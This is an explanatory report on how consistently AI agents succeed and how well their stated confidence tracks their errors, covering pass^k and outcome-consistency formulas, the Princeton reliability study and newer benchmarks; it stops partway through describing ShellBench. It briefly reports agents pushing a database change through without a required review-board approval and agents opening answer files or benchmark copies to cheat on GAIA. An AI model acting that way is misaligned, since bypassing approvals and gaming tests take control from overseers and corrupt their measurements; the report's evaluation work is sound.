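# Consistency and calibration in frontier AI agents: whether leading models differ, and whether they know when they are wrong

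## What does it mean for an agent to be consistent, and to know when it is wrong?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser, a database or a program that runs code. An agent handling a refund request, for example, can look up the order, check the policy and send the money, whereas a chatbot only replies with text. The software around the model, called a scaffold, gives the model its tools, carries out the actions the model chooses and feeds back the results. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, tested nine models on nine sets of tasks and stress that the scaffold has a large effect on both success and cost. Any score therefore measures the model and scaffold together.

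A run is one complete attempt at one task. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking each attempt, and accuracy is the share of runs that succeed. Developers mostly report accuracy alone, often from a single run of each task. Accuracy shows how often an agent fails, but not whether it fails on the same tasks each time or whether anything in its output warns the user when it has failed.

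People expect a colleague to be consistent and to know when they are wrong. In *New Paper*, a plain-language account of their research at Princeton University, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan describe a reliable coworker as someone who gets things right consistently, "not right today and wrong tomorrow on the same thing", and who admits being unsure instead of guessing confidently.

### Two agents with the same accuracy

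Suppose two agents handle the same hundred customer requests every week, and each averages 80% accuracy. One fails on the same twenty requests every week. The other has a one-in-five chance of failing each time it handles any request.

After a week, a user who checks the results knows which twenty requests the agent with fixed failures gets wrong. The user can give those to a human employee from then on and stop checking the other eighty. Reassigning failed requests does almost nothing for the agent with random failures. About sixteen of the roughly twenty reassigned requests would have succeeded the next week, and about sixteen of the eighty left with the agent now fail. Over five weeks, the agent with fixed failures gets the same eighty requests right every time, while the agent with random failures gets only about 33 right in all five weeks (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.328).

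*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the full Princeton study, uses the same contrast to argue that accuracy alone is not enough to decide whether to deploy an agent. If an agent consistently fails on the same identifiable tasks, developers can debug those failures or avoid giving it those tasks.

Trying again can remedy random failures, but not fixed ones. Where a wrong result is easy to detect, as with code that must pass a test, five independent attempts would all fail only about once in 3,000 tasks. Even without a test, the most common of five answers would be right at least 94% of the time. But retrying works only when an attempt changes nothing in the world, which rules out tasks such as issuing a refund. Users can avoid fixed failures only if they recognise them in advance, which is simple when the same requests come back every week and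 much harder when each one is new.

*No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) examined the most serious kind of failure, in which an agent damages the records it is working on. The study gave nine models write access to simulated business databases and repeated each of twenty tasks between 8 and 32 times. No model did damage on every run of any task. One task required a review board's approval before a change went through, and Claude Opus 4.6 pushed the change through without approval on 5 of 32 runs. A single test run would therefore miss the fault 84% of the time. Across the 13 pairs of model and task that produced damage in the study's first group of models, a single run would miss it 80% of the time on average. In a second group, set aside to confirm the result, the figure was 57.5%, though from only five pairs. Some of this randomness comes from the set-up. Khurdi used a temperature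 of 0.6, a setting that lets a model choose among likely next words partly by chance, and defends the choice by arguing that companies run their agents that way too.

### Four properties that can come apart

Accuracy and consistency are two of four properties worth distinguishing. An agent is consistent to the degree that repeated runs of the same task end the same way. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that approves a refund request on three of five attempts and denies the identical request on the other two.

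Calibration and discrimination both concern confidence, the probability of success that an agent assigns to its own work. An agent is well calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that about 80% of the jobs it rates at 80% succeed. Suppose that when a code-review agent warns of a bug with 90% confidence, it is right only 55% of the time. The agent is poorly calibrated, and a team that lets those warnings block changes automatically will hold up a lot of sound work. Discrimination is whether successes receive higher confidence than failures. An agent that assigns 70% to every job and succeeds 70% of the time has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so its confidence doesn't help the user choose which jobs to check.

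We say an agent "knows" when it is wrong if the numbers it states have these two properties. We make no claim about whether it is aware.

Accuracy, consistency, calibration and discrimination are separate properties, and none guarantees another. An agent that succeeds on a random 80% of its runs and always states 100% confidence is fairly accurate, but it is overconfident, not very consistent, and has no discrimination. An agent that fails nearly every task on every run is highly consistent. An agent that succeeds half the time on each task and always states 50% confidence has perfect calibration, but the lowest possible consistency and no discrimination. If it instead stated 99% after each success and 98% after each failure, it would have perfect discrimination but very poor calibration.

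An agent that never fails is consistent by definition, and it is calibrated if it always states 100% confidence. But Rabanser and colleagues argue that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that until they are perfect, two equally accurate agents can differ greatly in how safe they are to use. Consistency and calibration therefore still need to be measured separately from accuracy. In their plain-language account, they estimate that unpredictable failure would stop mattering for unsupervised, high-stakes work at 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, a range based on their judgement and not on an experiment.

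When the agent states its confidence also matters. Before a run, the best possible forecast for the agent with random failures is 80% on every request, so its confidence cannot distinguish the runs that will succeed from those that will fail. After the run, the record may contain the misread page or the wrong booking, and the agent could in principle find it. An inconsistent agent can therefore still know when it is wrong, if it is asked after the run.

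### GAIA and τ-bench

Most of the evidence comes from two benchmarks. One of them, *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023), tests general research skills with 466 questions that are simple for a person to understand but tedious to answer. One of the easier questions concerns a clinical trial of the bacterium *H. pylori* in acne patients, which ran from January to May 2018. The agent must find how many people the trial actually enrolled, according to the website of the US National Institutes of Health. To do this, it has to find the right trial record and read off the number, which is 90.

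That is a Level 1 question, which needs at most one tool and about five steps. Level 2 questions take roughly five to ten steps and a combination of tools, and Level 3 questions can require any number of steps and tools. Marking is automatic, and the agent's short answer must match the official one except for small differences in format. In 2023, human respondents scored 92% and GPT-4 with plugins scored 15%. The Princeton researchers use the benchmark's validation set of 165 questions.

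An agent may answer the same GAIA question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) gives two reasons: each answer depends on a chain of steps, and agents search the live web, where results can change between runs. Some of the inconsistency on GAIA may therefore come from the web rather than the model.

τ-bench is a simulation of customer service, which Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced in *τ-bench*. A second language model plays the customer, following a script that the agent cannot see. The agent has a policy document and a set of tools for reading and changing the company's database. In the airline part, the database holds 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations.

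In one airline task, a customer named Mia Li wants to fly one way from New York to Seattle on May 20, in economy, leaving no earlier than 11 a.m. and at the lowest price. She has three bags and wants no insurance. She wants to pay with two travel certificates, worth $100 and $250. She gives information only when the agent asks for it. Both direct flights leave too early, so the agent must find a connection, and the cheapest suitable one goes through Atlanta and costs $255. Airline policy allows only one certificate per booking. The correct outcome is one reservation with $250 charged to the larger certificate, $5 to the credit card she names, and no baggage fee, because her gold membership covers three bags.

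A program then compares the final state of the database with the correct one. The conversation can take any course, but the run fails if the database ends up with a wrong flight, a second certificate or a needless baggage fee. If the customer asked for information, the agent's replies must also contain it. Yao and colleagues concede that a run can pass this check even if the agent breaks a rule, for instance by booking without waiting for the customer to confirm. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original version, 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known faults in their wording or answer keys. The main Princeton results use the other 26.

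### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues based their idea of reliability on aviation, nuclear power and automotive engineering, where good average performance has never been enough. A nuclear reactor's protection system, for example, must respond the same way every time conditions require a shutdown. From these industries they drew four dimensions of reliability: consistency; robustness, which is stable performance when instructions or tools change slightly; predictability, which covers calibration and discrimination; and safety, in the narrow sense of limited harm when something goes wrong. This report focuses on consistency and predictability.

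The first version of the study, released in February 2026, covered 14 models. The final version, from June 2026, covers 15: six from OpenAI, five from Anthropic and four from Google. The oldest is Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, and the newest are Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which came out between February and May 2026. All three companies have released stronger models since.

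Each model attempts each task five times, which makes 825 ordinary runs per model on GAIA and 130 on the τ-bench airline tasks. Because 130 runs is a small sample, slight differences between models on τ-bench deserve little weight. Every model uses the same scaffold on a given benchmark, which makes the comparison fair, but the researchers acknowledge that a different scaffold might change the results. They also set the temperature to zero wherever a model allows it, to remove deliberate randomness. Agents that run at higher temperatures may be less consistent than these results suggest.

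After the agent finishes a task, the researchers ask it how confident it is, from 0 to 100, that its work is correct. The agent can still see the full record of the run, and the researchers prompt it to consider any errors it met and anything it was unsure about. Ordinary customers can ask an agent the same question, but the companies do not give them access to more elaborate methods, such as reading a model's internal probabilities.

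Princeton's public dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, shows the scores, which include real cases of agents that have one property without another. The GAIA rows below come from its *Benchmark* page for GAIA, and the τ-bench rows come from its *Claude 3 Haiku*, *GPT-5.2* and *GPT-5.5* pages. Apart from accuracy, each score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. A discrimination score of 0.5 means the agent's confidence gives no information about whether it is right.

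| Agent | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, most accurate of the 15 | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| GAIA, a middling agent | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| GAIA, least accurate of the 15 | 12.9% | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| τ-bench, GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| τ-bench, GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.41 |

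The most and least accurate agents on GAIA have the same consistency, 0.84, because one mostly succeeds and the other mostly fails. A consistency score therefore means little without the accuracy score. The least accurate agent is overconfident, and its stated confidence differs from its success rate by 62 percentage points on average. But its confidence separates its successes from its failures better than the most accurate agent's does. The third agent, whose accuracy falls between the other two, has the best calibration of the three on GAIA but by far the lowest consistency.

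## How is consistency measured?

Researchers measure consistency by running an agent several times on each task and comparing the results. The two most common scores depend only on whether each run succeeds. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed, both averaged over a benchmark's tasks. pass@k suits work where a test can pick out the one good attempt, and developers of code-writing models were already using it when Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k in 2024. pass^k is better suited to customer service, because every attempt reaches a customer.

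At k = 1, pass@k and pass^k both equal accuracy. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls. How quickly they change depends on how failures are spread across tasks. Of the two agents with 80% accuracy described earlier, the one that fails at random has a pass^5 of 0.33 and a pass@5 above 0.999. The one that always fails the same tasks scores 0.80 on both measures for every k.

Most real agents fall somewhere in between. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave agents 507 simulated business tasks, such as updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. One model, Qwen3.8-27B, succeeded on 52% of runs. It completed 89% of the tasks at least once (pass@20), but only 11% on all 20 runs (pass^20).

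### Estimating the scores from a limited number of runs

Raising an agent's observed success rate on a task to the fifth power overestimates its pass^5 on average, because a lucky set of runs raises the result by more than an equally unlucky set lowers it. For an agent that succeeds on eight of ten runs, this method gives 0.33.

Yao and colleagues avoid the problem by counting. There are 252 ways to pick five runs out of ten, and 56 of those picks contain only successes, so the estimate is 56/252, or 0.22. In general, for a task with c successes in n runs:

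pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and the benchmark's score is the average over its tasks. These estimates are unbiased, meaning that they average out to the true value over many repetitions of the experiment. They are also coarse when n is small. If n equals k, each task can only count as 0 or 1. Li and colleagues use the shortcut for their 20-run figures, which therefore tend to be too high.

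Both formulas assume that the runs are independent. If a refund from one run were still in the database at the start of the next, the agent would face a different task. Li and colleagues therefore restore the database and open a separate session with the tools before each attempt.

### The Princeton formula

A low pass^k can mean that an agent is erratic or that it is weak. An agent that fails every task on every run has a pass^k of zero, even though its results are perfectly repeatable. Rabanser and colleagues wanted a score that measures only repeatability, so that repeated failure counts as fully consistent.

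Their measure, outcome consistency, starts from the share p of a task's runs that succeed. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the variance of the results (their mean squared distance from the average) is p(1 − p). That is zero when all runs agree and reaches its maximum, 1/4, at an even split. Dividing the variance by 1/4 and subtracting the result from 1 gives

1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)²

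and outcome consistency is the average of this over all tasks. With five runs, a task scores 1 if the runs are unanimous, 0.36 if they split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two.

The score can also be calculated from how often two runs agree. Two independent runs of a task with success rate p both succeed or both fail with probability p² + (1 − p)². Doubling that and subtracting 1 gives (2p − 1)² again. At a success rate of 80%, two runs agree 68% of the time and the score is 0.36, so an agent that usually gets a task right can still score well below 0.5 on it.

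Here is an invented agent on five tasks:

| Task | Successes in five runs | p | (2p − 1)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a seat | 5 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Cancel a booking | 4 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| Add a bag | 4 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| Rebook a connection | 2 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Combine two vouchers | 0 | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| Average | 3 | 0.6 | 0.55 |

The agent's accuracy is 60%, its pass@5 is 0.80, its pass^5 is 0.20 and its outcome consistency is 0.55. The voucher task and the seat change add equally to its consistency, although it always fails the first and always completes the second. Another agent with 60% accuracy could have an outcome consistency of 1 if it always completed three tasks and always failed the other two, or 0.04 if it completed each task on three runs out of five.

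### The formula in the preprint

The first version of the study, a preprint, used a different formula that did not work as intended. It divided each task's variance by p(1 − p) rather than by 1/4. It also used the sample variance, which divides by one less than the number of runs. Statisticians use this to estimate the spread of a large population from a small sample.

For pass/fail results from K runs, the sample variance equals p(1 − p) × K/(K − 1), where p is the share of runs that passed. With five runs, the ratio in the formula was therefore 1.25 for every task with mixed results, no matter how they split. Each of these tasks scored 1 − 1.25 = −0.25, which the calculation replaced with zero. Tasks whose runs all passed or all failed have no variance, so they scored 1.

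Every task therefore scored either 1 or 0, and the average was the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. That share equals 1 minus the gap between pass@5 and pass^5, because the gap is the share of tasks on which some runs succeed and others fail. The invented agent above would have scored 0.40 instead of 0.55.

The share of unanimous tasks is a reasonable measure, but it is coarser than the smooth scale Rabanser and colleagues described, because a task with four successes in five runs scores the same as one with three. It also depends heavily on the number of runs. An agent that succeeds at a task 95% of the time has a 77% chance of getting the same result in all of five runs, but only a 36% chance in all of twenty.

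Four readers, Ben Crestel, Davi Valério, Jonathan Almeida and Adriana Prado, independently reported the mistake, and the final version uses (2p − 1)². Princeton's dashboard describes the fix as a switch from the sample variance to the population variance, which divides by the full number of runs. The divisor also had to change, from p(1 − p) to 1/4. The population variance is exactly p(1 − p), so with the old divisor the ratio would have been 1 and every mixed task would still have scored zero. An appendix to the final paper still describes the score as normalised by the largest variance possible "at a given accuracy level", which fits only the old formula.

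Because of the correction, comparing early results with later ones could show progress where none had happened. Rabanser and colleagues' plain-language account of the preprint reports outcome consistency of 30% to 75%, but those figures are the share of tasks on which every run had the same outcome. Under the corrected formula, each task with mixed outcomes scores 0.04 or 0.36 instead of 0. The same runs would therefore score between 0.33 and 0.55 at the bottom of the range, and between 0.76 and 0.84 at the top. The old GAIA scores can't be converted exactly, because the researchers also repaired the GAIA scaffold between the two versions, closing three routes by which agents could reach the answers.

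### What the corrected score can hide

The corrected formula still flatters erratic agents when the number of runs is small. Five flips of a fair coin can't split evenly, and sometimes they all land the same way. An agent whose every result is a coin flip should score 0, but with five runs it scores 0.2 on average. For a task with true success rate p and K runs, the expected score is

(2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K

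and the second term is pure excess. It shrinks as runs are added, to 0.05 for a coin flip with 20 runs. Because the excess follows a fixed rule, simple algebra removes it: multiply the published score by K, subtract 1 and divide by K − 1. With five runs, a published 0.84 becomes 0.80, and 0.60 becomes 0.50. The adjustment never changes the order of agents tested with the same number of runs. It does matter when comparing studies that used different numbers.

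A more serious problem is that low accuracy can raise the consistency score. An agent with a 5% chance of success on every task, whose successes are pure luck, has an expected score of 0.85 over five runs. An agent with an 80% chance on every task is far more useful and fails just as randomly, but its expected score is only 0.49. If a is the overall accuracy, outcome consistency can't fall below (2a − 1)². The least accurate agent in the Princeton study's GAIA results succeeds on 12.9% of runs, so it could not have scored less than 0.55. At 62.8% accuracy, the minimum is only 0.07.

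Rabanser and colleagues saw this effect when they sorted GAIA results by difficulty. Some models were more consistent on harder questions, probably, they think, because those models reliably fail them. The researchers designed their metrics to be independent of accuracy, but the corrected outcome score still depends on it.

*SEATauBench* (2026), a version of the customer-service tests in Southeast Asian languages, adjusts for accuracy differently, by dividing pass^3 by pass@1. This gives the share of an agent's successes that it can repeat, so an agent gets no credit for failing reliably. But the ratio still depends on accuracy. With five runs instead of three, an agent with the same chance of success on every task scores 0.41 at 80% accuracy and 0.66 at 90%, although its failures are equally random in both cases.

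The intraclass correlation comes closer to separating consistency from accuracy. It is the share of variation in results that comes from differences between tasks rather than between runs of the same task. An agent that always fails on the same tasks scores 1, and an agent with the same chance of success on every task scores 0, whether its accuracy is 5% or 80%. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025), which ran each question 64 times, reports a correlation of about 0.70 on FRAMES, a benchmark of retrieval and reasoning questions, but only 0.30 for GPT-4o on the hardest level of GAIA. The estimate becomes unstable when an agent succeeds or fails on nearly everything, because the results then vary very little. It also depends on the mix of tasks, since results differ less between tasks when all of them are equally hard.

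### Same path, same cost

Two runs can reach the same result by different routes. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that fulfils orders. On one run it checks the stock and then charges the card, and on the next it charges the card first. Both runs complete the order. But if something interrupts the second run between those two steps, the customer may have paid for an item that is out of stock.

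The Princeton study measures this trajectory consistency in two ways. The first compares how often each kind of action occurs in the two runs in each pair, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far two sets of proportions differ. The second compares the order of the actions by counting the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that would turn one run's list of actions into the other's, then dividing by the length of the longer list. The study subtracts both distances from 1, so that higher is better. Suppose one run looks up the customer, looks up the flight and then books, and another looks up the flight, then the customer, and then books. They score 1 for kinds of action because their proportions are identical, but 0.33 for order because two of the three steps would have to change to make the lists match.

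All 15 agents on the dashboard are more consistent in the kinds of action they take than in the order they take them. Averaged over GAIA and τ-bench, scores run from 0.77 to 0.90 for kinds of action and from 0.58 to 0.78 for order. Rabanser and colleagues call this a "what but not when" pattern and take it as a sign of weak planning. But some of the gap is built into the measures, because two runs with the same order must also have the same mix of actions, while runs with the same mix can differ in order. The two distances are also in different units. A change of order is not always a fault, since it makes no difference whether an agent looks up the customer or the flight first. The researchers suggest leaving trajectory consistency out of the overall score where varied approaches are welcome.

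Resource consistency measures how much an agent's use of resources, such as money, time or calls to the model, varies between runs. For each resource, the study divides the standard deviation across runs by the average, which gives the typical swing as a fraction of the usual amount. If r is the average of these fractions, the score is e^(−r). A typical swing of 20% gives 0.82, and a swing as large as the average gives 0.37. The dashboard's scores of 0.68 to 0.81 correspond to typical swings of very roughly 20% to 40%, with more variation on GAIA than on τ-bench. A company that pays for each call can't budget precisely for such an agent, even if all its answers are right.

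The dashboard also shows an overall consistency score, which gives equal weight to outcome, trajectory and resource consistency. An agent can raise this score by making its steps or resource use more similar across runs, even if it doesn't get the same result any more often. Outcome consistency alone is a better guide to whether the result will repeat.

### Why repeated runs differ

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. At temperature zero it always picks the most probable one, so the same input should give the same output, but in practice the output sometimes varies.

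Part of the reason is rounding. Computers round at each step of a calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. When two tokens are almost equally probable, that difference can change which one ranks higher. In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced most of the problem to how companies serve their models. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch's size affects how it carries out the arithmetic. Batch size changes with demand, so an agent's choice of word can depend on how many other people are using the model. The lab rejected the usual explanation, that parallel processors finish their work in an unpredictable order, because a model's calculations seldom include a step where that order would matter. The software developer Simon Willison found this argument convincing.

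Engineers can remove this source of variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode for the SGLang serving software that gives repeatable output but runs about 34% slower on average, compared with 61.5% slower for Thinking Machines Lab's earlier version. This helps people who run a model on their own machines, but customers who use a model through a company's service have no control over the batches.

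One changed word can alter the rest of an agent's run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that automated tests can mark. They tested three openly available models with two scaffolds, running each combination on every problem ten times at the model's recommended temperature and ten times at zero. With one model, DeepSWE-preview, pairs of runs typically diverged at the fifth token at the recommended temperature and at the 56th at temperature zero, both within the first 1% of a run.

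In one case at temperature zero, two runs of Qwen3-32B were identical for 93 tokens. Then one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". In the first run, the model searched a single file, put its new code in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched the whole folder, read more of the code and succeeded.

Setting the temperature to zero did not make the benchmark scores any steadier. Qwen3-32B's accuracy still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% across ten identical tests with one scaffold. Individual tasks also kept switching between success and failure. The study's largest gain from retrying, 24.9 percentage points from pass@1 to pass@5, came at temperature zero. With the typical spread Bjarnason and colleagues saw, confirming a two-point difference in accuracy between two agents takes about nine full tests of each, and confirming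 a one-point difference takes 36.

Some variation comes from outside the agent, such as changes to the live web on GAIA. On τ-bench, the database behaves identically each time, but the simulated customer's wording changes between runs, so even a deterministic agent would face a slightly different conversation each time. Yao and colleagues consider this an advantage because an agent should be able to handle the same request in different words. But a τ-bench consistency score therefore reflects the simulated customer as well as the agent.

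The Princeton study sets the temperature to zero only for ordinary models. The makers of reasoning models, which write out lengthy working before they answer or act, don't let users choose a temperature, so Rabanser and colleagues run those models at their default settings. Reasoning models therefore keep a source of randomness that the others have lost, which probably lowers their measured consistency compared with ordinary models. The size of the effect is hard to estimate, because setting the temperature to zero achieved so little in Bjarnason and colleagues' tests.

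Setting the temperature to zero may instead lower the ordinary models' accuracy. With the same scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature but only 20.4% at zero, while Devstral-2 did equally well at both. Small differences in consistency between reasoning and ordinary models may therefore come from the settings rather than the models. Comparing reasoning models only with each other reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because each company chooses its own default settings.

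## Do the most capable models differ in consistency?

The most capable models do differ in consistency, but how much depends on the task. On GAIA's research questions, GPT-5.5 gets a different result on a repeat run about one time in four, compared with one time in ten for the four most accurate agents in the Princeton study. On τ-bench's airline tasks, it is among the most consistent. Two benchmarks from late 2026 cover newer models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is much more consistent than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on very easy questions, but the two are almost equally consistent on everyday computer tasks. More accurate models tend to be more consistent in these newer results, but the Princeton results include clear exceptions.

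### GPT-5.5 on GAIA and τ-bench

GPT-5.5 is the fifth most accurate of the 15 agents in Princeton's GAIA results, at 62.8%, but its outcome consistency of 0.60 is the third lowest. The four more accurate agents all have an outcome consistency of 0.83 or 0.84. GPT-5.5's scores on Princeton's *Agent* page match this row. The rows for GPT-5.2 and Claude 3 Haiku can be identified from the dashboard's averages over both benchmarks, but the names of the top four agents cannot.

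| Agent | GAIA accuracy | GAIA outcome consistency | Chance that a second GAIA run changes the result | τ-bench accuracy | τ-bench outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate on GAIA | 79.2% | 0.84 | 10% | 80.8% | 0.86 |
| Second | 76.2% | 0.83 | 11% | 82.0% | 0.79 |
| Third | 73.3% | 0.84 | 10% | 84.7% | 0.90 |
| Fourth | 68.5% | 0.84 | 10% | 80.7% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.60 | 25% | 79.5% | 0.83 |
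| GPT-5.2 | 33.2% | 0.58 | 26% | 60.3% | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 12.9% | 0.84 | 10% | 20.5% | 0.76 |

The chance of a changed result is calculated from the consistency score, after removing the excess caused by a small number of runs. For the four unnamed agents, the τ-bench figures are calculated by subtracting the GAIA scores from the dashboard's averages, so the consistency scores could be off by 0.01 or 0.02.

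Luck in the choice of questions can't explain GPT-5.5's low consistency score on GAIA. With 165 questions, the error from question choice is at most about 0.04 for GPT-5.5 and 0.03 for each leader, far less than the 0.24 gap. Accuracy doesn't explain much of the low score either. The fourth agent is only six percentage points more accurate than GPT-5.5, but its results change less than half as often.

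OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.2 has the same weakness. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, accuracy on GAIA nearly doubled, while outcome consistency rose only from 0.58 to 0.60. Princeton's researchers also found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable overall on GAIA than the models they replaced. Their measure of overall reliability includes robustness and predictability as well as consistency.

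τ-bench gives a different picture. According to Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the model scores 0.829 for outcome consistency and ranks second of 15 for overall reliability. On outcome consistency alone, it is about third. Its instability on GAIA is therefore not a general trait. GAIA differs from τ-bench in several ways that could matter: it uses the live web, leaves the agent freer to choose its own steps, and runs on a different scaffold. The Princeton results can't separate these causes.

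The τ-bench scores are also too coarse to rank the leading models. The published figures for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.2 and Claude 3 Haiku fit three runs of each task, not the study's usual five. GPT-5.5's 79.5% success rate equals 62 successes in 78 runs, and no whole number of successes in 130 runs gives that percentage. Its consistency score implies mixed results on five of the 26 tasks. The scores on Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* pages imply six and seven mixed tasks, respectively. The highest score in the table, about 0.90, corresponds to three. GPT-5.5 therefore has only two more mixed tasks than the most consistent agent and two fewer than Claude 3 Haiku, a model from early 2024.

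### Answer leaks in the GAIA scaffold

Before publishing the final results, Princeton's researchers found and closed three loopholes that could let agents cheat on GAIA. First, the scaffold passed only the question to the agent, but the agent could open the folder containing a file with both the question and the correct answer. The researchers removed the answers from that file. Second, the names of folders that held attachments revealed that the task came from GAIA, so the researchers disguised them. Third, in many cases agents had gone straight to a site that hosted a copy of the benchmark and looked up the answer, so the researchers blocked common sites that host GAIA.

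These leaks could raise or lower measured consistency. An agent that looked up the answer on every run would seem accurate and consistent, while one that found it only on some runs would seem inconsistent. Blocking the common sites can't rule out copies elsewhere on the web or answers that a model memorised during training.

The researchers also repaired ordinary faults. One was a missing software component that had made agents fail every task involving an Excel spreadsheet. Because failing every time counts as consistent, this fault raised consistency scores, and repairing it could lower an agent's score while making the agent more useful.

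### Easy questions, asked again and again

In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a test of how often leading models fail questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 prompts covering 20 basic skills, such as counting, simple arithmetic and following instructions. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The models answer each prompt in a single reply, with no web search or other tools, so the exam measures the consistency of the model alone, without a scaffold or a long chain of actions.

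The prompts form 136 families of four. Each family has one original question, called the seed, and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 79 families include images and 57 are text only. DeepMind keeps 432 of the prompts private so developers can't train models on them.

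The main score, family pass^4, is the share of families for which a model answers correctly on all 16 attempts, four at each of the four prompts. It therefore measures consistency both when the same question is repeated and when the question changes slightly.

DeepMind sampled each prompt six times. The measure builds on Yao and colleagues' pass^k, and if it uses their counting formula, even one mistake lowers the score sharply. Suppose a model gives 23 correct answers out of 24 on a family of four prompts. There are 15 ways to pick four of the six answers to the prompt it once got wrong, and only five avoid the mistake, so the family's score drops from 1 to 1/3.

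Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, including the companies' leading models and their faster, cheaper ones. The top five answered correctly on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but their family scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, with an average of 85.8%. All five scored 100% on a best-case version that requires only one success in four attempts, so they can answer the questions but don't do so every time.

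In *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, Faisal (2026) gives scores for individual models. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 97.8% on single attempts and 92.4% on families. GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper OpenAI model, scored 97.3% on single attempts, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 96.8%. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that these two models also came second and third on families. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% on families, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%.

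With 136 families, the margin of error is roughly 4 or 5 percentage points for GPT-6.2 Astra and 7 for Claude Fable 5.2. The gap of almost 19 points between them is too large to attribute to chance.

GPT-6.2 Astra's errors are concentrated in a few families. It got all 16 answers right for 92.4% of families, but would have done so for only 70% if each answer had an independent 2.2% chance of being wrong. A developer could therefore find and fix many of its weak spots. Across all the models, 73% of wrong answers came from misreading images, most often by misjudging a position or direction or miscounting objects.

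### What choosing hard prompts does to the result

Between May and June 2026, DeepMind researchers wrote candidate seed questions and put each one four times to five older models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They kept a question only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong, so the questions are not a random sample. Each question also had to be easy to explain, solvable without expert knowledge and surprising for a leading model to fail.

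This procedure removes most of the questions that models answer reliably. A question that each of the five models had a 0.1% chance of getting wrong would pass the filter only 2% of the time, compared with 88% at a 10% error rate. The exam therefore overstates how often models fail on easy questions in general. Someone who asks GPT-6.2 Astra simple questions should expect it to fail on fewer than one kind in thirteen.

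The filter also exaggerates the gap between single attempts and repeated success, because questions that a model always gets right would have had no gap. It affects comparisons between models less, since all 18 faced the same prompts, but those comparisons may not be completely fair. Two of the five older models came from Google, two from Anthropic and only one from OpenAI. If new models tend to fail the same kinds of questions as their predecessors, the exam contains more questions that suit OpenAI's models. Nobody has measured this effect.

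People also make mistakes on these questions. According to Faisal, DeepMind kept a seed only if at least three of four human raters answered it correctly, and the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. The best models score higher. A person who made random errors at the raters' rate would answer 16 in a row correctly only about 21% of the time.

### Everyday tasks with tools

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on the newest models. It covers 19 models, tested between 7 November and 2 December 2026, and has 100 tasks based on patterns in more than 10 million real requests to personal assistants. Each model attempted each task three times in every combination of five scaffolds and three effort settings, which control how much the model reasons. One model was not tested in one scaffold, leaving 84,600 runs. These results replace those in a November preprint, which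 covered 12 models and 53,100 runs.

In one task, the agent must choose a restaurant for four people and write a short note explaining the choice. It has 180 files, including emails, receipts, a calendar and a group chat. An old web page lists one restaurant as open, but a recent email says it is closed for a private event. Two diners have allergies, and one has to be back online by 8:45 p.m.

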